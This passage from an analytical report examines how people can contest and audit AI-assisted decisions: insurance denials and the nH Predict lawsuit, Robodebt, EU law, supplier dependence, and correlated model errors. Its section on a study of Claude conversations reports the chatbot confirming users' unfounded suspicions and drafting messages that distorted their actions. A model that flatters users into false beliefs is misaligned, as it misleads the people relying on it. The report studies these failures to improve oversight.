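| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | 60 of 400 | 15% |
| Wrongful refusals that appeals corrected | 18 of about 1,515 | 1.2% |

The last figure says most about contestability, and nobody can calculate it from appeals alone.

Reversals are also an imperfect sign of error. A claimant may win because she sent a new medical report, or because the office found it cheaper to pay than to argue. A low reversal rate may mean that first decisions are careful or that reviewers just repeat them. If appeals fall after an office adopts an AI system, the office may be making fewer mistakes, or its letters may have become too vague for claimants to see what they could challenge.

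A re-review has its own sources of error. Reviewers should not see the recommendation or the assessor's decision, and the office should mix in some grants so that reviewers cannot assume every file is a refusal. Including grants also lets the office check whether it wrongly grants applications as well as wrongly refusing them. Reviewers should first judge the file as it stood on the day of the decision, then say whether a missing document would have changed the result.

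Even careful reviewers make mistakes that can distort the estimate. Suppose they catch 90% of wrongful refusals but also find fault with 5% of correct ones. If w is the true share of wrongful refusals, they will find fault with 0.9w + 0.05(1 − w) of the files. If that share is 15%, w is about 11.8%, or roughly 1,170 unchallenged wrongful refusals instead of 1,500. To learn how often reviewers err, the office can have two of them review the same files independently, and include some files that a court has already decided.

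### A random re-review of insurance denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, describes a real re-review in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Medicare Advantage is the part of the US public insurance programme for older people that private insurers run. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they may gain by refusing care.

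The watchdog randomly sampled 250 of the requests for advance approval that 15 large insurers denied in one week of June 2019, and later excluded some as ineligible. Coding experts checked each file, and physicians examined the medical records where necessary. From the sample, the watchdog estimated that 13% of the week's 12,273 denied requests, or about 1,600, met Medicare's coverage rules.

Within three months, the insurers had reversed wrongful denials amounting to only 3% of all denials, which left about three-quarters of the wrongful denials (10 of the 13 percentage points) in place. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed was reversed, but most were not appealed.

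An earlier review by the same watchdog found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials appealed between 2014 and 2016. Taking 75% as the error rate would have overestimated it almost sixfold, though the 75% figure covers different years and includes refusals to pay for care already given.

The 13% may be too low, because the watchdog checked its findings of error more thoroughly than its findings of no error. A panel of three discussed each case in which a physician found that a denied service was medically necessary, but when the physician agreed with the denial, the panel discussed the case only if the physician wanted to consult. But denying a request that met the coverage rules did not necessarily break the law. Medicare officials said that insurers could add their own evidence-based criteria if these did not contradict the rules, and the official guidance was too vague to settle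 some cases.

Many of the wrongful denials came from those added criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI. Others followed requests for documents that were unnecessary or already in the file. An employee who applied the added criteria perfectly would still refuse necessary care, with or without an AI system, so the remedy is to change the criteria.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In November 2023, families of patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the insurer used the forecasts to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary.

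According to the complaint described in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer decided he could safely go home from a nursing facility while a physical therapist's notes still described weak and paralysed muscles. He lost his appeal, stayed another year until his death, and paid about $150,000. In CBS News's *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, naviHealth's spokesperson says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not decide coverage. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), the company adds that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

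Two later sources supply evidence from outside the complaint. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which documents the company must hand over. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, gives the waiting times from the same federal report in *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*.

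| Step | Alleged in the lawsuit | Shown by court records or federal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the AI | The forecast replaced doctors' decisions | The insurer's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide; the court has not ruled on whether they did |
| Usable reasons | Staff could not share the tool's reports with patients or their doctors | No finding |
| Affording to object | About 0.2% of policyholders appealed | Patients and providers appealed 18% of refused admissions |
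| Fresh review | The insurer overrode doctors' judgment with the forecast | Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's refused admissions when patients appealed |
| Reversal in time | Lokken lost his appeal and paid for a year of care | Appeals over admission took about six days, but 17% took ten days or more |
| Official's freedom to disagree | Managers disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecast | No finding; the court ordered the company to produce appraisal, pay and disciplinary records |

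The two columns cover different decisions. The federal figures are about whether a patient may enter a nursing facility, while the lawsuit is about when payment for a stay should end, so the 97% reversal rate is not an error rate for nH Predict. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* says that naviHealth uses an algorithm for both kinds of decision, but LeadingAge represents care providers, who have a financial interest in approvals.

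The lawsuit's best-known claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, comes from the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. That figure and the 0.2% appeal rate match the proportions in the worked example, which had 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if both figures are accurate, the error rate among the 99.8% of denials that were not appealed is unknown.

The federal figures for admissions leave a similar gap. Across all 19 insurers, people appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal concerned a correct denial, at least 17% of all denials were wrong (0.18 × 0.95). Nobody knows how many of the unappealed 82% were wrong, so the total could be from 17% to 99%. The HHS Office of Inspector General concludes only that insurers initially refused necessary care to some patients. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage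 plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that some reversals may also happen because a contractor and the insurer that hired it apply different policies. The Inspector General's office plans to examine a sample of case files, which could narrow the range.

Other evidence points to incentives beyond the tool. According to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), UnitedHealth Group refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 71% for long-term care hospitals. The court accepted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. naviHealth refused only 14% of admissions to nursing facilities. The comparison shows that an insurer can refuse care at very high rates without the tool, but it does not rule out that the tool adds to refusals, since these kinds of care differ in cost and in who qualifies. For-profit insurers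 also refused nursing-facility admissions more often than non-profit ones, at 13% against 8%.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate report that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict program in 2019. Because the company started using both at the same time, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the program's forecasts from that of new managers or new targets.

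A target may largely explain why employees follow an algorithm's forecasts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news site STAT that internal documents set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If a manager applied that goal to the total for 100 patients whose forecasts averaged 17 days, the leeway would be 17 days out of 1,700, and a single patient who needed 17 extra days would use it all. An employee who knew that the forecast was wrong but followed it to keep her job would not be showing automation bias. Abolishing the target might help her, but better training in how to question the forecast would do little.

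In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but he let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code, data or rules. The court did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

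Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected policyholders, and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on a class action or on the merits. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar suit, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

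A verdict for the families would establish that the company broke its promise about who decides, but would not by itself show that the forecasts were slanted. If the company won, it would still be unclear whether its physicians made their own judgments or approved what the forecast implied.

### Robodebt and the limits of individual appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people with much simpler technology. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and the government would demand that she repay benefits.

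The Federal Court of Australia said in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. In July 2023, a royal commission, an official public inquiry, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

The scheme failed at several of the five steps. Early letters did not explain the averaging, so people could not see what to correct. To disprove a debt, they often needed payslips from years before, and many paid because they could not find them. Those who reached a tribunal could win, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. But the government did not appeal those rulings to the level where decisions would have been published, and it kept using the same method against everyone else.

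An investigator should therefore also measure what the office does after it loses an appeal. For each reversal, they can count how many other files contained the same mistake and how many of those the office reopened. If Lind's office reverses one refusal because the system undervalues chronic pain, but reopens none of the other 39, the appeal has corrected one decision without fixing the cause.

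Robodebt is strong evidence of how people can lose the ability to challenge decisions, but it is weak evidence about dependence on AI advice. The scheme went wrong because it used an unlawful rule and made people disprove debts that the government had not proved. No official had to place too much trust in a sophisticated recommendation. Tests for over-reliance would have missed the problem, since staff who followed the procedure perfectly still produced unlawful debts.

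### What European law requires

European Union law turns some of the five steps into rights. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

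In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every decision. A bank had refused a loan to someone scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

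The Court did not set a percentage that counts as drawing strongly on advice. Lind's follow rate of 97% would look bad, but many of her decisions might have matched the advice even if she had not seen it, as in Dane County. An office that withholds the advice in a random sample of files would have much better evidence of how much the advice changes decisions. The ruling applies more clearly to a bank that treats a low score as a refusal than to an official who reads each file and sometimes overrides the system.

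In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

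Lind's office could produce that kind of explanation with a version of the swap test. The office would change one relevant fact in the file at a time, such as how long the claimant can stand, and report which changes consistently turned the refusal into a grant over repeated runs.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Three articles matter most for contestability:

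- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist in decisions about them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could cover a refusal that Lind signed.

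The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter containing Articles 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. Article 86 is in another chapter but relies on the same definition of high-risk systems. Anyone invoking one of these articles should check its date in the current text of the Act. The timetable does not affect the two court rulings, because they interpret the data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018.

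### Whether the institution can change its mind

An office may treat every claimant's appeal fairly and still be unable to challenge the AI system that advises it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe this as a problem of delegation. As a government replaces staff with an AI system, it loses the expertise it would need to take the work back. They call this "failure by success", because early efficiency gains encourage wider use, which makes withdrawal harder.

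In a survey experiment in Britain, descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions drew attention to opaque systems, irreversible dependence or the lack of any way to appeal, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to descriptions, so finding out whether a particular office has lost control requires testing that office.

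One test is whether the office can get an independent second opinion. It can give 200 closed files to another adviser and see where the two advisers disagree. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that Anthropic's model Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that the US government uses. An agency that compared two of these products might be asking the same model twice. Even two different models may share a bias if they learned from the same past decisions, so some of the files should also go to experienced assessors who work without AI.

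Another measure is whether the office could decide claims without the system. Suppose Lind and nine colleagues decide 4,000 claims a quarter, and each claim would take 40 minutes longer without it. The office would need almost 2,700 extra hours a quarter, or between five and six more full-time assessors. If recruiting and training them takes nine months and the supplier can end the contract with three months' notice, the office faces six months of growing delays. Testing the present staff without the system would show whether they could also keep up the quality of their decisions.

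The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026 shows how quickly a supplier relationship can break down. As Goodwin and Salem recount, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. The government announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products across federal agencies, but later softened its position to allow continued use.

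Goodwin and Salem take the six-month delay as a sign that the designation owed more to institutional pressure than to a real security threat. Agencies may also have had no quick replacement, and both explanations could be true. We can't tell how long a full exit would have taken, because the government changed course before completing one. One practical obstacle, according to Goodwin and Salem, is that programmers may have used Claude to write software that now looks like any other. An agency could stop buying Claude and still be unable to certify that none of its suppliers' code came from it.

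In this dispute, the supplier could refuse certain uses, and the customer could threaten the supplier's business. Some people will welcome a company's refusal to assist surveillance, while others will object that a private firm should not limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Goodwin and Salem instead complain that procurement contracts settled the matter without public input, and they want Congress to set the limits. A small benefits office has neither Congress nor the Pentagon's buying power behind it, so its protection comes mostly from what it secures before signing: a copy of its records in a form other software can read, notice of updates, and enough time to leave.

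The office should then practise replacing the system. It could move one type of claim to another supplier or to unaided staff for a month, and record how long the change took, which records would not transfer, and how many claimants waited longer for a decision. If it cannot do this for one type of claim, it should not assume that it could replace the whole system within the notice period.

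## Looking for signs in usage records and across many users

Every test so far needs somebody to set it up. Most AI systems keep records of ordinary use, which cost little to collect and cover far more people than an experiment can. Records can reveal problems too rare for an experiment to catch. If a problem occurs in one conversation out of 1,300, an experiment with 500 conversations has about a two in three chance of missing it. But records have no comparison group, and they seldom contain the right answer.

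### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that her colleagues are spying on her;
- distorted value judgments, as when a user lets Claude decide whether his partner is a bad person;
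- distorted actions, as when a user sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it, although it does not reflect what she wants.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers measured potential because a transcript can show that Claude endorsed a conspiracy theory, but it often can't show whether the user believed it. In moderate and severe cases, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

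| Distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | about 0.05% | 0.53% | none found |
| Actions | about 0.02% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

The last column gives shares of all conversations. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, about one in ten contained signs of actual distortion. For actions, the share was about one in 50.

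About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software. (A chart in Anthropic's article about the study shows a figure nearer 9.5% for relationships.) Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and seldom invented falsehoods.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the same scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "mild" would come within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for a distortion.

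When an event is rare, even a low rate of rating errors can distort the count. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to detect such an error rate. But the study probably also missed some real harm, because people rarely return to a chat to report that its advice went badly. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

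### Why reliance did not count as a harm

The researchers also rated how much each user relied on Claude, but they classed reliance as an "amplifying factor", a condition that may make distortion more likely but is not itself a distortion. The other amplifying factors were emotional attachment, personal vulnerability and treating Claude as an authority. They defined harm by whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions are true to their own values. A patient who relies heavily on a good doctor can meet both conditions, and an office can likewise depend on accurate advice without being captured by it.

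Distortion was more common in conversations where users seemed more reliant, which supports the classification. But the same model rated distortion and reliance from the same transcript, so a conversation that sounded alarming may have received high ratings for both.

The reliance scale would also miss much of the dependence that matters in an office. It picks up statements such as "I can't get through my day without you", and only about one conversation in 2,500 reached the severe level. Lind could follow 97% of her system's recommendations for years without typing anything like that. A lost skill also counts as harmful in the study only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so the ratings can't replace an unassisted test.

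### Approval, a rising trend and other limits

To cover a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for it more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, partly because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved, which fits the experiments in which people were content with slanted advisers.

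Developers often train chatbots with preference models, which predict how much people will like an answer, so approval of this kind could make the problem worse. The researchers tested one preference model on 360 invented prompts that invited distorting answers. On these prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of distorting answers much.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, and no one has established why. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the releases alone are unlikely to explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may also have changed which conversations they rate. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations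 are troubling and better models then eliminate 500 complaints about simple failures, the troubling share doubles from 2% to 4% even though no one's conversations have become worse.

The study has other limits. It treats each conversation separately, so it does not show whether a user came back 40 times or talked to a friend before acting. The researchers could not observe users' values, and someone who sends a break-up message Claude wrote may have wanted to say just that. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in low figures, although the company published several unflattering ones. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations, but the researchers released their prompts and rating scales so others could apply them to other chatbots.

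### What officials say and what records show

Public records could show how much officials use AI, but only if offices keep and release them. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit in December 2025 that he often used chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch, he said he would ask Claude for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the answer and ask again, usually four or five times. The organisation used freedom of information law to request the prompts he had written as minister. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role.

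In taz's *KI in der Politik*, AlgorithmWatch's founder dates the ministry's denial to February 2026 and says it covered 6 May to 31 December 2025. The ministry has since confirmed that Wildberger uses AI as a working tool and prepared several published texts with its help. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that Die Zeit ran his texts through detection software, which rated an April newspaper article as almost entirely AI-written and a March one as mostly AI-written. The ministry said AI supports human judgment but does not replace it.

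Both articles appeared after the period the request covered, so the February answer may have been true. AlgorithmWatch's founder thinks this unlikely and suspects that the ministry relied on a distinction between private and official use that nobody could follow in practice. He is a party to the dispute, but the distinction is hard to make when a minister uses a chatbot to organise his thoughts.

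Nothing here shows that Wildberger received slanted advice or lost his own judgment. Two hours a day is at most a sign of dependence. The case is better evidence about contestability, because people can't challenge the influence of advice if they can't find out that a minister received it.

Other requests produced little more. The German research ministry also said that its minister did not use chatbots officially, and the Chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT as technology secretary, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious".

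Without usage records, a match between a decision and a chatbot's advice doesn't prove that the advice was used. In April 2025, observers noticed that new American tariffs matched a formula that several chatbots suggested for eliminating trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch accepts that nobody can prove a connection, and officials could have arrived at such a simple formula themselves. A dated record of the officials' prompts might settle the question.

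### Which records to keep, and what they cost

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for officials, Helming and Marsh recommend keeping a short record whenever a chatbot could affect the goals, options or arguments behind a decision. The record should explain what the chatbot contributed, what the official accepted or doubted, and whether the official considered other ways to frame the issue. A reviewer should at least be able to see the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes. Using a chatbot to copy figures into a table would normally need no record.

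In their example, an official preparing a brief on traffic congestion lists the groups affected and the main trade-offs before opening the chatbot. Her manager can see what changed afterwards. This is a useful way to record a first answer when the task has no single recommendation to accept or reject.

Such a record contains only what the official remembers and chooses to disclose. An investigator would also want an automatic log of the model's version, its full answers and the final decision, at least for a sample of cases. Knowing the version helps the investigator work out when a slant began, and with the full answers the investigator can look for omissions that the official never noticed.

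These logs seriously compromise privacy. Prompts about disability claims contain diagnoses, and a complete log would show managers every half-formed thought their staff typed. Officials who dislike this may switch to private accounts, leaving the office with no record of their prompts.

Protecting privacy also makes some questions harder to answer. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining single conversations, and they used rated conversations for the long-term trend because Anthropic deletes other conversations sooner. An office could compromise by logging only consequential decisions, replacing names with codes that only an independent investigator can link back to people, and deleting all but a random sample after a year.

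The codes would let the investigator follow one person over time. The investigator might find, for instance, that an assessor who used to take six minutes to accept a recommendation now takes 40 seconds. She may have become faster at reading files or stopped reading them, and the share of planted errors she catches would help show which.

### When ten opinions count as fewer than two

Even a complete record of one official's work would not show what happens when everyone consults the same system. If ten officials separately conclude that a policy will fail, a minister has good reason to listen. If all ten asked the same chatbot, they may have repeated one judgment ten times. Statisticians estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth with the formula

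effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one person's mistakes give no clue to another's. If r is 1, everyone makes the same mistakes. The formula works because averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, while correlation makes the remaining variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large.

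Ten officials with r = 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more officials would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here. If two officials each got ten of 100 files wrong and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about one file. With r = 0.6, they would both be wrong on six or seven.

Lind decides her files alone, so making the same errors as her colleagues does not make her decisions worse. These shared errors matter when people check each other's work. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority decision will be right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all make the same errors.

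Sharing a scoring system also matters to people who would normally try elsewhere after a refusal. If five banks each refuse 4% of good borrowers by mistake, almost no good borrower will be refused by all five when the banks' errors are independent, but 4% will be when the banks share one system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Peng and Garg later found that, in matching markets, sharing a rule can help applicants find suitable matches, although it makes results more variable for those at high risk.

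### How often different models make the same mistakes

Three studies suggest that giving an office's staff different models would restore less independence than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models' forecasts of real events. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers.

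| Study | Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Kohli | nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |

The newest models in the table were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models. According to Kohli, it found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of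 the time on some benchmarks.

Two of these correlations need careful interpretation. Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. By that measure, forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, even though none has made a mistake. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

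A group of models with a low effective number can still give good advice. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the group counted as 3.8 independent advisers, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The majority of the three leading models that counted as 1.4 was right slightly more often (93.3%). An office that only wants the best answer may reasonably prefer those three, but to know when its usual adviser is wrong, it needs another adviser whose errors differ.

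Showing officials several models at once can make matters worse if the officials count each model as a separate vote. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which small panels of AI advisers improved people's accuracy compared with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. Strong agreement within a panel encouraged over-reliance. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused.

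### Whether people's work is converging

There is less evidence that people's judgments have converged. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards AI models' forecasts, but movement towards the true outcome explained the shift, and Spiro detected no separate effect of AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its later forecasts also dated from early 2023, when few forecasters had much experience with chatbots, so it is weak evidence about people who use them every day.

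Writing gives clearer signs of convergence. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews studies in which people who wrote with AI produced work in more similar styles, even when they used models from different companies. But similar wording doesn't always mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared entries to Kaggle data-science contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but he found no evidence that the contestants' approaches did. So if ten refusal letters contain identical phrases, each file may still have been read separately.

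### Agreement on correct answers

Helming and Marsh advise officials to treat similar chatbot answers as "shared influence", not consensus. That is a sensible precaution, but people also agree because they are right. If ten assessors all grant a claim that plainly meets the legal test, nothing has gone wrong. The formula therefore uses the correlation of errors rather than the rate of agreement.

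Errors can also coincide because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on a baseline, and that a simple baseline ignores difficulty. Suppose two assessors never consult each other or any AI. Both are always right on easy files and right 60% of the time on hard ones, and half the files are hard. Each is right 80% of the time overall, so the simple baseline predicts that they will agree on 68% of yes-or-no decisions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They will in fact agree on 76%, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.25.

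Difficulty does not seem to explain most of the correlation between models. On Kohli's main dataset, it accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap in accuracy between his panel and an independent one. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models stayed the same on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. However, they judged difficulty by the errors of weaker models, which may not show what is hard for the leading ones.

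The cause of shared mistakes doesn't matter to someone who relies on a second opinion, because two people who make the same mistake cannot correct each other. Showing that the AI causes them requires comparing decisions made with and without its advice. Lind's office could have ten assessors decide the same several hundred closed files, with advice on a random half. If r is 0.2 without the advice and 0.6 with it, the ten assessors are equivalent to about 3.6 independent opinions without it and 1.6 with it. The advice might also reduce their individual error rate from 15% to 4%. The office would then have good reason to keep the system and to have some of its reviewers work without it.

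## Combining the results: three offices compared

Offices A and B are invented benefits offices that have used AI advice for three years. Last quarter each decided 1,000 claims, granting 600 and refusing 400. Each has its own AI system, and each system was right in 950 cases. Staff in each office overrode 40 recommendations, so each office's follow rate was 96%.

An investigator then ran the other tests.

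| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 96% | 96% |
| Overrides that corrected an AI error | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 974 | 922 |
| Planted errors caught | 39 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Accuracy without the AI, before it arrived and now | 80%, then 79% | 80%, then 70% |
| Wrongful refusals found on re-review | 14 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Wrongful refusals already reversed on appeal | 10 | 2 |
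| Effect of swapping an irrelevant detail | none detected | advice shifts towards refusal |

The follow rate does not reveal any of this. A's staff corrected 32 errors and overrode eight correct recommendations, which gives 950 + 32 − 8 = 974 correct decisions. B's staff corrected six errors and overrode 34 correct recommendations, which gives 922, fewer than the 950 they would have got right by following every recommendation.

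Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard index that puts both kinds of mistake into one number:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A's staff overrode 64% of the wrong recommendations and 0.8% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 2.7. B's staff overrode 12% and 3.6%, for a d′ of about 0.6. People who overrode at random would score zero.

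### The verdicts on A and B

Office A depends heavily on the system, but its reliance is well founded. Without the system, its staff would be 79% accurate and make about 210 errors in 1,000 claims, compared with 26 now. The system is right more often than the staff and has no detectable slant, the staff catch most of its mistakes, and appeals had corrected all but four of the wrongful refusals.

B shows all three signs of capture, and each makes the others worse. The advice leans towards refusal, the staff rarely notice when it is wrong, and 58 wrongful refusals remain in place after appeals. Replacing the system would not be enough, because at least 16 of the 60 wrongful refusals came from the staff's own overrides, even if all 44 of the system's errors that the staff let through were wrongful refusals.

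With the system, B decides 922 claims in 1,000 correctly, far more than the 800 its staff would have managed before it arrived. This makes it weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, at least by total errors. Switching the system off now would raise errors from 78 to about 300 in 1,000 claims, because the staff's own accuracy is now 70%. B should first reopen the refusals and correct the slant, and rebuild its staff's skill while the system is still running.

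B's poor results could share a cause, so the investigator should not treat them as independent evidence. If half of the experienced assessors left last year, their departure could explain the low catch rate, the bad overrides and the fall in unaided accuracy. Testing only the people who worked there throughout would help to show whether it does.

### Office C

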